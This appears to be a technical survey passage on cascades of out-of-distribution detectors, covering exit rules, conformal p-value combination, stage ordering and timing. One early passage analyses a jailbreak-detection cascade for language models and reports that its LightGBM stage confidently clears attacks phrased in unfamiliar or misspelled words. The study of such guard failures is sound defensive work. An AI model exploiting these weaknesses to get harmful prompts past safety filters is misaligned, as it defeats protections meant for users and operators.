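A two-sided exit can wrongly clear OOD inputs and wrongly flag ID inputs without any review, as the first stage does with five OOD and 20 ID inputs in the example. The case for the window assumes that such errors are rare because an input far from the threshold is probably on the correct side. That is plausible for two copies of the same network, which tend to give similar scores. It is less certain for reconstruction error and sampling, which measure different things. A blank image can have a reconstruction error so low that it falls far outside any window, and the first stage would then clear it even if sampling would have flagged it.

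Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* how often confident errors can occur on unfamiliar inputs. Their cascade detects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety rules. A filter first looks for known patterns, then the LightGBM classifier estimates the probability of an attack from the prompt's words and characters. If this probability is within a margin δ of 0.5, the prompt goes to Mamba-130M, a small neural network.

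The cascade was tested on prompts from five collections not used for training. Widening the margin δ from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, from 0.478 to 0.573, and raised the average time from 39.4 to 42.9 ms. On prompts from familiar collections, the wider margin changed F1 by only 0.001, so it was most useful on inputs that differed from the training data.

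F1 is a poor guide to how well the cascade worked, however, because 97% of the unfamiliar prompts were attacks. A system that flagged everything would have scored 0.985. The counts are more informative:

| | Attacks caught, out of 3,196 | Harmless prompts falsely flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter and LightGBM | 889 | 3 |
| Full cascade with δ = 0.15 | 1,286 | 7 |
| Mamba-130M on every prompt | about 3,116 | 42 |

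The full cascade missed 1,910 attacks. Mamba-130M misses only about 80 when it runs on every prompt, so the earlier stages must have cleared at least 1,830 attacks, or 57%, without passing them on. Majhi and colleagues give a higher figure of 72.2% for confident errors, but this seems to include 397 attacks that the cascade passed on and caught. They explain that LightGBM gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so it classifies an attack in new words as harmless. Running Mamba-130M on everything would catch far more attacks but would also wrongly flag many more harmless prompts, although 100 harmless prompts are too few to measure that rate precisely.

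An even wider margin catches more of these errors but saves less. In another test, with deliberately misspelled attacks, Majhi and colleagues raised δ from 0.05 to 0.35. F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.65, and the share of prompts passed on rose from 4% to 34%. The starting F1 of 0.35 is hard to reconcile with the F1 of about 0.94 on misspelled prompts in their main results, so only the direction of the change is informative.

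Some detectors fail so badly on new kinds of data that no moderate window would help. Wisell and Sekeh found that one detector, which compares an image with the names of the known classes, had an AUROC of 0.977 at telling everyday photographs from pictures of plants. On tissue images its AUROC was 0.312, so normal images usually scored higher than OOD ones. As the first stage of a cascade, it would tend to clear the OOD images and flag the normal ones, and only images with scores inside the window would go on to the next test.

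Running the second stage on a random sample of the cleared inputs is a poor way to find confident errors when OOD inputs are rare. In the worked example, the first stage clears 7,905 inputs from a batch of 10,000, and five of the cleared inputs are OOD. Checking 1% of the cleared inputs would take about 2,400 units per batch, and the sample would include one of the five in only about one batch out of twenty.

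## The case for doing without a cascade

When one stage of a cascade makes a confident error, the error is final because the later detectors never run. A system can avoid this by running every detector on every input and combining the scores, or by relying on one good detector.

### Why weak evidence can add up

People who favour combining scores argue that letting each stage decide alone throws away evidence. Suppose two detectors give ID inputs scores that follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An early-flagging cascade with a threshold of 1.96 at both stages wrongly flags about 5% of ID inputs in total. It accepts an input that scores 1.8 on both detectors, because neither score crosses the threshold, yet only about 0.5% of ID inputs have scores that add up to 3.6 or more. A single threshold of 2.33 on the sum would flag this input and would also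 wrongly flag 5% of ID inputs.

Clearing inputs early can also lose evidence. If an input would score 0 on the first detector and 4 on the second, the cascade would probably clear it before running the second.

Whether adding helps depends on the OOD inputs. The table gives detection rates for three kinds, assuming that their scores also have a standard deviation of 1:

| Average scores of the OOD inputs | Separate thresholds | One threshold on the sum |
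|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 3 and 0 | 85% | 68% |
| 3 and −3 | 85% | 5% |

In the last row, the second detector scores the OOD inputs as even more normal than ID inputs, as an autoencoder may do with a blank image. The two scores cancel out, so their sum can't distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) use a similar example in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to argue against simply adding scores when nobody knows what the OOD inputs will look like.

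Combined detectors also need to detect different things. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) compared 28 scores in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* and found that some complement each other while others are redundant. An engineer therefore has to choose which ones to combine, preferably without relying on the OOD inputs the system will later receive.

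### Conformal p-values

Raw scores from different detectors rarely share a scale. A conformal p-value solves this by ranking a new input among a calibration set of n ID inputs:

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (1 + n).

Suppose nine calibration inputs have scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and a new input scores 5.5. Two calibration inputs score at least as high, so p = (1 + 2)/(1 + 9) = 0.3. A score of 100 would give p = 0.1, the lowest value possible with nine calibration inputs. At least 19 calibration inputs are needed to reach p = 0.05.

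Unlike a score, a p-value is lower for more unusual inputs. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it ranks highest about one time in ten. More generally, the chance that an ID input gets a p-value of t or less is at most t. This holds for any distribution of scores, so engineers can use p-values to compare a reconstruction error with a distance or a measure of disagreement.

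### A bound on false flags

The more p-values a system computes, the more likely it is that one of them is low by chance. Magesh and colleagues correct for this with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once:

1. Compute K scores for the new input and convert each to a conformal p-value.
2. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
3. Compare the i-th lowest with the limit iα/(CK). Here α is the highest acceptable false-flag rate, and C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).
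4. Flag the input if any p-value is at or below its limit.

With three scores, α = 10% and ε = 1, the limits are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Suppose an input has p-values of 0.015, 0.017 and 0.4. The lowest is above its limit of 0.009, but the second lowest is within its limit of 0.018, so the system flags the input. Two fairly low p-values can therefore be enough to flag an input when neither would be on its own.

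The sum in C allows for any dependence between the scores, which matters because they all describe the same input. The constant ε allows for chance variation in the calibration set. A smaller ε raises the detection rate but requires more calibration inputs.

Magesh and colleagues prove that the false-flag rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of drawing a calibration set for which the bound fails. Many earlier guarantees hold only on average over all possible calibration sets, which is less useful to an engineer who has just one. The theorem assumes that the calibration set is large enough and comes from the same distribution as future ID inputs, and it does not bound misses.

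The correction matters in practice. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) describes a filter that accepts an input only if it passes three detectors, each with its own conformal threshold set to flag 5% of ID inputs. The filter has no joint guarantee, so false flags can add up as they do under early flagging, reaching as much as 15% of ID inputs.

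Stricter limits also cause more misses. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) cites this loss of detection power as a reason to use conformal prediction only during training, where it helps generate artificial outliers.

Even with a bound on false flags, most flags can be wrong when OOD inputs are rare. Ma, Zou and Liu address this in *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by applying multiple testing to a stream of inputs instead of to several scores for one input. Their method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong.

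### What combining scores gained in tests

Magesh and colleagues combined eleven scores from a CIFAR-10 classifier: Mahalanobis distances from five layers, five scores based on how strongly pairs of features respond together (Gram scores), and the energy score. These are the detection rates at a false-flag rate of 10%:

| OOD images | Mahalanobis distance, one layer | Gram scores, summed | Energy | All eleven scores |
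|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 82.8% | 96.0% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ImageNet | 85.5% | 92.3% | 76.8% | 97.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 91.0% | 95.9% | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 90.0% | 95.1% | 80.1% | 97.7% |

Much of the improvement over a single Mahalanobis distance came from using more layers rather than more kinds of detector. The distances from all five layers detected 96.9% of ImageNet images without the other scores. They detected only 87.9% of house-number images, where the Gram scores accounted for most of the improvement.

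The combination was also more consistent across OOD sets. With a second type of classifier, the energy score alone detected 96.9% of the LSUN images but only 42.4% of the house numbers, while nine scores together detected between 94.6% and 97.8% of every OOD set.

Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, developed a rule that adds up moderate evidence without letting one normal-looking score cancel it. They convert each p-value to a z-value, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs. If a higher z means a more unusual input, each z contributes

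- z²/2 if z is at least 0.25, and
- 0.25z − 0.03 if z is lower.

This rule gives a total of 3.2 for scores of 1.8 and 1.8, and 3.7 for scores of 3 and −3. With two independent detectors, a threshold of about 2.1 keeps false flags to 5% or less, so the rule would catch both inputs.

In a test with 24 scores per image, CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a false-flag rate of 5%, the new rule detected 86.2% of OOD images on average, compared with 80.1% for a Benjamini–Hochberg rule. Two older rules did as well; one adds up z-values and the other adds up the logarithms of p-values. The new rule did slightly better than both when the OOD images came from a CIFAR-10 class left out of training.

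Reehorst and Schniter can also bound false flags by calibrating the combined score as a single score with a conformal p-value. This needs no correction for the number of detectors. Their model assumes that the scores are independent. If they aren't, the detection rate may fall, but the bound still holds. The detection rates above don't test the bound, because the thresholds were set on the test images themselves.

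### Combining layers of a language model

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, applied conformal p-values to two medical language models, one for eye care and one for mental health. Their detector switches off more and more of a layer's most active neurons until the model's answer changes in meaning, as judged by a second language model. They expect answers to OOD questions to change sooner, so the score is 1 minus the share of the layer's neurons switched off.

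One method is to compute a p-value for each of three layers, take the average and double it. The doubling keeps the bound on the false-flag rate valid however the layers depend on each other. For example, p-values of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 give a merged value of 0.047, which is low enough for a flag at the 5% level. The Bonferroni method, which multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of layers, would give 0.06 and no flag.

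On two sets of OOD questions, the merged p-value had an AUROC of 0.83 and 0.91 for the eye-care model, compared with 0.77 and 0.83 for the best single layer. Combining the layers with the Bonferroni method gave only 0.67 and 0.79, which was worse than using the best single layer. For the mental-health model, the merged p-value had an AUROC of 0.95 and 0.96, only slightly higher than the best single layer's 0.93 and 0.94.

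Converting a single layer's score to a p-value raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77 in one test, which is hard to explain because the conversion should leave the ranking of questions unchanged apart from ties. The two versions may have differed in how they handled questions with no defined score. In the latest of the three layers, 44% of the eye-care model's calibration answers never changed within the limit of 30 neurons.

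The false-flag rate stayed within the bound for the eye-care model but exceeded it for the mental-health model at some higher settings. Gupta and colleagues suspect the calibration data did not represent the normal questions well enough. The method also needs a lot of computation. It switches off five neurons at a time, so three layers can require up to 18 extra answers per question, each followed by a call to the judge.

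### READ and COOD

Jiang, Ge and colleagues, in *READ*, combine reconstruction error with distance to the nearest class by measuring both in the classifier's feature space. An autoencoder first reconstructs the image, and the classifier then processes both the original and the reconstruction. If their features are z and ẑ, the score is

S(x) = d(z, nearest class centre) + λ · d(z, ẑ),

where d is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Both parts therefore use the same units. The weight λ is 1 for images that are unusually easy or hard to compress compared with the training images, and 0.5 for all others. This gives reconstruction error more influence on very simple images, which autoencoders often reconstruct too well.

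With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the distance alone had an average FPR95 of 46.3%, reconstruction error alone 55.3%, and their plain sum 37.6%. Adding the weight λ and slightly altering each image lowered the rate to 28.5%. READ needs an autoencoder and a second classifier run for the reconstruction, and altering the image adds a gradient calculation and another run. A cascade with the same two detectors would need none of the extra classifier runs and could skip the distance test for some images.

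In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues combine 19 measures of each photograph using a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. They train it to separate ID from OOD images. The trees can learn that a measure matters only in some cases, so even a weak detector may contribute. Training the forest requires labelled OOD examples, which a cascade doesn't need if its thresholds come from ID data alone.

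On a collection of photographs of 8,142 species, COOD detected 83.3% of images of other things at a reported false-flag rate of 1%, compared with 54.3% for the classifier's top probability. However, the 1% covers only photographs that the classifier identified correctly. Both methods wrongly flagged about 5% of all ID photographs. The OOD images for training and testing also came from the same collection, so the result doesn't show how well COOD would detect kinds of images absent from its training examples.

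### The case for one good detector

A system with a single detector has one threshold, and engineers can set its false-flag rate directly on a calibration set. Every input takes about the same time, unlike in the ImageNet cascade of Xia and Bouganis, where some images took twice as long as others. Engineers also don't have to tune anything between stages or work out how changing one detector affects the inputs that reach the next. If the classifier runs anyway, a single distance or energy score adds almost no computation.

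Extra detectors can also make results worse. Reehorst and Schniter left out one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated it as OOD. At a false-flag rate of 25%, combining four related scores from one strong detector caught 80.3% of the OOD images. Adding 20 other scores reduced this to 75.2%, because most of them were much weaker on this task. The strong detector's original score alone caught 79.5%, so even the best combination gained less than one percentage point.

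READ shows a similar weakness on some datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the energy score, which takes one classifier run, had an FPR95 of 50.5% on CIFAR-100 images, while READ had 76.5%. On Places365 scenes, the rates were 40.9% and 75.5%. Autoencoders reconstruct such photographs about as well as ID ones, so reconstruction error adds mostly noise.

It is hard to choose the right detector in advance. Energy beat READ on these two sets but did much worse on textures, with an FPR95 of 52.5% against 10.3%. An engineer who expects one kind of OOD input and has examples to test with can reasonably choose a single detector, but one who doesn't know what will arrive has a stronger reason to use several.

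### Carrying evidence forward in a soft cascade

Defenders of cascades reply that combining scores requires computing every score for every input. In the example with 10,000 inputs, running all three detectors takes about sixteen times as much computation as the early-clearing cascade. Nearly all of that computation goes into the repeated-sampling detector, so the objection applies mainly to it. The eleven scores that Magesh and colleagues combine all come from one run of the classifier, and a cascade could use such a combination as a single stage.

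The multiple-testing rule itself allows some early exits. If one p-value is below the lowest limit, the system will flag the input whatever the other detectors find, so it can skip them. But this saves little computation when OOD inputs are rare, because the system still has to run every detector on an ordinary input.

*Robust Object Detection via Soft Cascade* (Bourdev and Brandt, 2005) proposed a middle course for detecting objects in images, called a soft cascade. It adds each new test result to a running total and stops when the total falls below the limit for that point, whereas each stage of Viola and Jones's face detector starts again from zero. Bourdev and Brandt report that their detector matched the best published ones in speed and detection rate while using fewer features.

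Suppose three OOD detectors produce z-values, and an ordinary early-clearing cascade clears any input that scores below 0.5 at any stage. It would clear an input with scores of 2.5, 0.3 and 2.4 at the second stage, despite the high first score. A soft cascade might instead add up the scores, clear the input if the total is below 0.5 after the first detector or below 1.0 after the second, and flag it if the final total exceeds 2.85. The same input has running totals of 2.5, 2.8 and 5.2, so the soft cascade runs all three detectors and flags it. An input with scores of 0.6 and 0.3 has a total of only 0.9 after two detectors, so the soft cascade clears it without running the third, which uses repeated sampling.

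The cascade of Xia and Bouganis already works partly in this way, because it averages the scores of all the networks run so far. With different kinds of detectors, an engineer first has to convert the scores to a common scale, such as z-values. Adding the scores also brings back the risk that a very low score cancels a high one.

A soft cascade gives no protection against a bad first score, such as a blank image's low reconstruction error, because no earlier evidence can offset it. Its stopping limits also need careful tuning. In *Multiple-Instance Pruning for Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors*, Viola and Zhang describe choosing the best detection rate for each stage of an ordinary cascade as an unsolved problem, and propose an algorithm that sets a soft cascade's stopping limits during training. They work on object detection, where engineers have labelled examples of what they want to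 find.

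## How much computation the order of the stages saves

A cascade saves computation but uses less evidence than a combined score would. Each stage's computation per input, c, and its pass-on rate, p, are enough to predict the saving.

### The average computation per input

Every input goes through the first stage, a share p₁ goes on to the second, and a share p₁p₂ reaches the third. The average computation per input is therefore

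C = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃.

In the early-clearing example, 1,085 of 10,000 inputs reached the distance test and 288 reached repeated sampling. This gives C = 1 + 0.1085 × 2 + 0.0288 × 30, or about 2.1 units per input, compared with 33 for running all three stages. The formula works for every exit rule, even if the stages aren't independent, as long as each p is the fraction of all inputs that reach that stage.

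*An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (Grieshop, 1972) traces the formula to a 1959 paper by H. Walter Price on factory inspection. Inspectors put each item through a series of tests and reject it at the first failure. Price found the cheapest order by calculating the cost of every possible order. A year later, L. G. Mitten proved that sorting the tests by a simple ratio gives the same result.

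### Why the cheapest order sorts by c/(1 − p)

A stage that uses c units of computation per input and decides a share 1 − p of its inputs uses c/(1 − p) units per decision. Mitten's rule is to run the stages in increasing order of this ratio.

Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026) prove the rule in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* by swapping neighbouring stages. They assume the stages are independent, so each stage passes on the same share of the inputs it receives, whatever its position. Let A and B be neighbouring stages, and let r be the share of all inputs that reaches the pair.

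- A before B costs r(c_A + p_A c_B).
- B before A costs r(c_B + p_B c_A).

Swapping them makes no difference to the other stages. Earlier stages have already run, and later ones receive a share r·p_A·p_B either way. So A should go first if c_A + p_A c_B is less than c_B + p_B c_A. Rearranging gives c_A(1 − p_B) < c_B(1 − p_A), which is the same as

c_A/(1 − p_A) < c_B/(1 − p_B).

If the stages are not sorted by this ratio, at least one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair reduces the computation. Repeating these swaps sorts the list, so no other order can use less computation than the sorted one.

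Starting with the test that uses the least computation sometimes increases the total. Suppose test A uses 1 unit per input and passes 90% of inputs on to the next test, while test B uses 4 units and passes on 50%. Running A first takes an average of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 units per input, and running B first takes 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. Dividing each test's computation by the fraction of inputs it doesn't pass on gives 10 for A and 8 for B, so running the test with the lower ratio first gives the right order.

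Starting with the test that decides the most inputs can be a much bigger mistake. Running a 30-unit detector that decides 95% of inputs before a 1-unit detector that decides 80% takes about 30 units of computation per input on average, while the reverse order takes 7. Paranjape and colleagues saw the same pattern in 500 simulations with 50 random filters each. Running the least computationally demanding filters first always took somewhat more computation than the sorted order, while ranking by pass-on rate alone was erratic and occasionally took a great deal more. They simulated independent filters, so the results illustrate the theorem but don't show how well it fits real detectors.

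Researchers in several fields have found versions of this rule. In scheduling, W. E. Smith showed in 1956 that running jobs on one machine in increasing order of duration divided by weight, where weight measures importance, minimises the weighted sum of their finishing times. Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, applied the idea to looking for a lost object, representing each look as a triangle whose base is the effort it requires and whose height is its chance of success. Every complete search plan contains the same triangles, and placing the steepest first leaves the smallest area above them. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) lists other names for the problem, including pipelined filter ordering and satisficing search.

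The same paper extends the rule to voting, where a system stops only after k tests have failed and otherwise runs them all. A cascade that rejects an input only after two or three detectors flag it works this way, so sorting by c/(1 − p) also minimises its computation if the detectors are independent and can run in any order.

### When the order matters most

The order makes a large difference only if the stages decide many inputs. The table compares all six orders of the three detectors on ID inputs only, which make up 99% of the traffic in the running example. *Hierarchical Testing Designs for Pattern Recognition* (Blanchard and Geman, 2005) uses a similar approximation, calculating average computation from background inputs alone. The early-clearing stages pass on 10%, 20% and 10% of ID inputs, and the early-flagging stages each pass on 99%.

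| Order | Early clearing, units per ID input | Early flagging, units per ID input |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, distance, sampling | 1.8 | 32.4 |
| Distance, reconstruction, sampling | 2.8 | 32.4 |
| Reconstruction, sampling, distance | 4.0 | 32.7 |
| Distance, sampling, reconstruction | 8.0 | 32.7 |
| Sampling, reconstruction, distance | 30.1 | 33.0 |
| Sampling, distance, reconstruction | 30.2 | 33.0 |

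Under early clearing, the worst order takes about 17 times as much computation as the best. The difference is only 2% under early flagging, because nearly every in-distribution input goes through all three detectors whatever their order.

### Stages that overlap

Blanchard and Geman call independence the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Suppose stages A, B and C each take 1 unit of computation per input and would decide 60%, 50% and 40% of all inputs. The rule puts them in that order. If B decides only inputs that A also decides, and C decides exactly the inputs that A leaves, then the order A, B, C takes 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 units per input on average. The order A, C, B takes only 1.4, because no input reaches B.

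Babu, Motwani and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters*, deal with overlap by choosing one stage at a time. They start with the filter that decides the most inputs per unit of computation, then repeatedly add the filter that decides the most of the remaining inputs per unit. This method finds the order A, C, B in the example. It doesn't always find the best order, but they prove that the computation it requires is within a small constant factor of the minimum.

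Ünlüyurt (2025) notes in *Sequential testing problem*, a review of the field, that finding the best order for dependent tests is NP-complete in general. No known method therefore solves large cases quickly. With three stages, an engineer can simply compare all six orders, but ten stages have about 3.6 million.

The rule also depends on each stage taking the same amount of computation in any position, but the distance test takes less if an earlier stage has already run the classifier. The order of detectors at different depths of one network is fixed, because the deeper layers need the output of the earlier ones.

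### When the order changes the decisions

A cascade with early flagging flags an input if any stage finds it suspicious, and one with early clearing flags it only if every stage does. Neither rule depends on the order of the stages, so an engineer can rearrange them to save computation without changing which inputs the system flags, as long as the thresholds stay fixed. The same logic applies to the machines in *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025), which work only if every part works, so once a test finds a broken part, the other tests can't change the verdict.

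With two-sided exits, the order of the stages can change the result. If the autoencoder would clear a blank image and repeated sampling would flag it, whichever detector runs first decides the outcome. An engineer who reorders such a cascade has to measure its false flags and misses again.

*Quit When You Can* (Wang, Gupta and You, 2018) describes an algorithm that chooses the order and the thresholds together, for ensembles that sum the scores of many models. The algorithm is given a limit on how many decisions may differ from those of the full ensemble. For each position in the order, it tries every remaining model and sets that model's two thresholds to stop as many inputs as the limit allows. It then picks the model that needs the least computation per input stopped, which is c/(1 − p) measured on the inputs still undecided. The resulting cascades ran two to four times as fast as the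 full ensembles. The method needs no labels because it compares decisions only with those of the full ensemble, so it also preserves the ensemble's mistakes.

### When a cheap first stage pays for itself

Suppose a system already runs a detector that costs c₂ per input, and an engineer considers putting a cheaper gate in front of it. The average cost changes from c₂ to c₁ + p₁c₂, so the gate saves computation only if

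c₁ < (1 − p₁)c₂.

The gate saves computation only if it decides more than a share c₁/c₂ of the inputs, where c₁ and c₂ are the computation per input for the gate and the stage after it. If the gate uses 1 unit and sampling uses 30, the gate has to decide more than 3.3% of the inputs.

In the running example, the early-flagging first stage decides 159 of 10,000 inputs, or 1.6%. Placing it directly before sampling would raise the average computation per input from 30 to 30.5 units. Even if it caught every OOD input, it would decide only 2% of inputs, including its false flags. At the example's detection rate of 60%, it would start to save computation once about 4% of inputs were OOD. The early-clearing first stage decides 89% of inputs and would lower the average to 4.3 units.

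The term c₂ should include all the computation that an early exit avoids. Garey (1972), in *Optimal Test Point Selection for Sequential Manufacturing Processes*, studied the same kind of saving for products such as semiconductor devices, where rejecting a faulty item early avoids the cost of processing it further. Similarly, a flagged input may be able to skip the classifier and everything after it, but a cleared input still needs a prediction.

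A gate that fails this test may still be worth keeping for better detection.

### Why less computation may not save time

A cascade never needs more computation than running all its detectors on every input, but it can take longer. Three detectors that need 10 ms each finish in 10 ms if they run in parallel on separate processors, but an input that goes through all three in sequence takes 30 ms. This delay matters most for systems with a deadline for every input, and the average time per input does not show it, as in the window-based cascades described earlier.

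If each test has its own processor, reaching the highest throughput may require using several orders at once. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* gives an example with two tests. The first can handle 1 item per unit of time and passes on half of the items it receives, while the second can handle 2 and passes on a quarter. Sending every item to the faster test first gives a throughput of 2 items per unit of time. Sending a quarter of the items through in the opposite order keeps both processors fully busy and raises the throughput to about 2.3.

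Sometimes speed improves just as the computation suggests. In *IDK Cascades* (2017), a cascade of image classifiers used 37% less computation and processed 1.6 times as many images per second, which is what 1/0.63 predicts. Hossen, Mistry and Kamal (2026), in *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, had a very different result on a small, inexpensive computer. Their autoencoder clears normal pictures of fabric, and a larger network looks for defects in the rest. The cascade processed 13.45 images per second, compared with 9.86 for the larger network alone, so it was 1.36 times as fast. They then split the time per image into two parts:

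| Time per image | Larger network alone | Cascade | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the networks | 47.77 ms | 45.36 ms | 2.41 ms |
| Loading images and other handling | 53.63 ms | 28.97 ms | 24.66 ms |
| Total | 101.40 ms | 74.33 ms | 27.07 ms |

The cascade program loaded new images while the networks were busy, whereas the program for the larger network alone did one thing at a time. This overlap, which is unrelated to screening, accounts for 91% of the improvement. Hossen and colleagues estimate, but did not test, that the larger network alone would process 18.65 images per second with the same overlap, which would make it faster than the cascade.

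Even the 2.41 ms saved in the networks is doubtful. In the cascade, the autoencoder took 22.67 ms per run and the larger network 42.47 ms, so the autoencoder had to clear more than 53% of the images to save any time, but it cleared only 47%. The reported saving appears only because the larger network took 47.77 ms per run when it ran alone. If it had taken 42.47 ms there too, the cascade's networks would have taken about 7% longer than the larger network alone.

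The autoencoder passed on too many normal images. If a share π of images has defects, and the first stage passes on a share d₁ of those and b₁ of the normal ones, its pass-on rate is

p₁ = πd₁ + (1 − π)b₁.

The autoencoder passed on every image with a defect (8% of the total) and 49.3% of the normal images, so the fraction passed on, p₁, was 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.493 = 0.534. Of the 133 images passed on, 113 were normal. If only 1% of images had defects, p₁ would fall only to 0.50. If the autoencoder passed on 1% of normal images and still caught every defect, the time in the networks would fall to about 26.5 ms. Hossen and colleagues did not test whether it can do both.

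### Adjusting the cascade as traffic changes

Pass-on rates depend on the mix of inputs, so a cascade that works well can become a poor one when the mix changes. *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge* (Daghero, Moghaddam and Kjærgaard, 2026) describes a system for a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, that adjusts its stages while it runs. The system classifies images and does not detect OOD inputs. Each early stage is a small network that recognises one class and has two thresholds. If the network's score is above the upper threshold, the system accepts the class and stops. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system tries the next small network. If the score is between the two, the system goes straight to a large model.

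A controller tracks how often each class appears, puts the networks for common classes first and switches off those for rare ones. All the small networks need the same amount of computation, so this order roughly follows the c/(1 − p) rule. The controller also adds up the time for every active stage and the large model, and removes stages if the total could exceed the deadline.

Daghero and colleagues tested the system on photographs of soil and on CIFAR-10. In the changed mix of classes, a class without its own small network became five times as common.

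| Average time per image | Large model only | Fixed cascade | Adaptive cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil, original mix | 14.24 ms | 5.66 ms | 5.82 ms |
| Soil, changed mix | 14.24 ms | 9.81 ms | 5.96 ms |
| CIFAR-10, original mix | 33.65 ms | 30.35 ms | 28.32 ms |
| CIFAR-10, changed mix | 33.65 ms | 30.14 ms | 28.28 ms |

The controller slowed the system slightly when the soil mix stayed the same, but saved almost 4 ms per image when the mix changed. Reordering can account for little of that saving, because each small network takes only 0.44 ms. During the soil test, the system also loaded a new small network for the class that had become common, which kept many images from reaching the large model. The cascades were up to 4% less accurate than the large model.

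### Measuring the saving for a particular system

An engineer can estimate the saving by running every detector on a random sample of real traffic and recording each detector's computation and score for each input. These records give the pass-on rates for any order, including the effect of overlap, so the engineer can calculate C for every order and for versions with a stage left out. The sample doesn't need labels, because the computation depends on the stages' outputs, not on whether they are correct. With 1,000 inputs, the margin of error for a pass-on rate near 10% is about two percentage points.

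Babu and colleagues keep such records up to date while their system runs. They run the remaining filters on a random sample of the items that a filter has dropped, and store the recent results. In the early-clearing example, running all three detectors on a random 1% of inputs would add about 0.3 units per input to the cascade's 2.1.

To measure the time saved, the engineer has to time both the cascade and the expensive detector by itself on the device that will be used, with the same image loading and the same overlap between steps. Each needs several runs, because a small computer slows down as it heats up. A system with a deadline also needs timings for its slowest inputs. If the early stages clear inputs as in-distribution, most OOD inputs go through every stage, so these timings should be taken when OOD inputs are unusually common.

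## Whether later stages correct earlier mistakes

When a stage ends the process with the wrong decision, no later stage can correct it. The exit rule determines which mistakes become final in this way.

### Mistakes that become final

A first stage can wrongly clear an OOD input or wrongly flag a rare but legitimate ID input. Suppose a cascade for handwritten digits starts by testing reconstruction error. A blank image can have an error close to zero, so a cascade that clears low scores will accept it, even if repeated sampling would have flagged it. The autoencoder may poorly reconstruct a 7 with a crossbar and a long curl if the training set had few like it. A cascade that flags high scores will then reject the digit, even if its features are close to those of other sevens.

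| Exit rule | First-stage mistake that is final | First-stage mistake that a later stage can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Early flagging | Flagging an ID input | Letting an OOD input through |
| Early clearing | Clearing an OOD input | Finding an ID input suspicious |
| Two-sided exit | Either one, if the score is outside the window | Either one, if the score is inside the window |

When OOD inputs are rare, avoiding misses conflicts with saving computation. Early clearing saves by far the most computation, but it makes a first-stage miss final. Early flagging gives every later stage another chance to catch the missed input while saving almost no computation.

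### How overlapping mistakes change the result

Suppose an early-clearing cascade has two stages, each of which would flag 95% of all OOD inputs if run on its own. The cascade flags an input only if both stages do. It therefore detects 95% of OOD inputs if both stages miss the same 5%, but only 90% if they miss entirely different inputs. If their mistakes are independent, it detects 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, which is almost the worst case.

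Under early flagging, overlap affects false flags in the way described earlier for three stages. The table gives both rates for both rules, assuming that each stage has a detection rate of 95% and a false-flag rate of 1% on all inputs:

| | Same mistakes | Independent mistakes | No shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early clearing, detection rate | 95% | 90.25% | 90% |
| Early clearing, false-flag rate | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
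| Early flagging, detection rate | 95% | 99.75% | 100% |
| Early flagging, false-flag rate | 1% | 1.99% | 2% |

If two stages have detection rates d₁ and d₂, an early-clearing cascade has a detection rate of at least d₁ + d₂ − 1 and at most the smaller of the two. If they have false-flag rates a₁ and a₂, an early-flagging cascade has a false-flag rate of at least the larger of the two and at most a₁ + a₂.

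Under either rule, the second stage changes the results only when its mistakes differ from the first stage's. It then corrects one kind of mistake and adds some of the other.

Real detectors usually make partly correlated errors. If two detectors each miss 5% of OOD inputs and their scores for OOD inputs follow a joint normal distribution, the second catches 95% of the first one's misses when the scores are uncorrelated, about 86% when the correlation is 0.30, and about 56% when it is 0.75.

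### Why detectors that share features fail together

Feature collapse can make several detectors miss the same input. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives a fox much the same features as a cat, the fox passes the distance test. The class scores depend on the same features, so the classifier confidently labels the fox a cat. If only the last layer uses dropout, repeated runs also start from those features and will probably give similar results.

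*CORE* (2026) measures how strongly the two scores in several combined detectors correlate. One of these detectors, NNGuide, uses the energy score and the distance to the nearest training examples, both computed from the full feature vector. Their correlation was 0.75 in a test with house numbers as the OOD images, so the distance mostly repeated the information in the energy score. The CORE detector computes its two scores from separate parts of the feature space. Their correlation was 0.30 in the same test and 0.40 in another with a larger network, and each score detected OOD images that the other missed.

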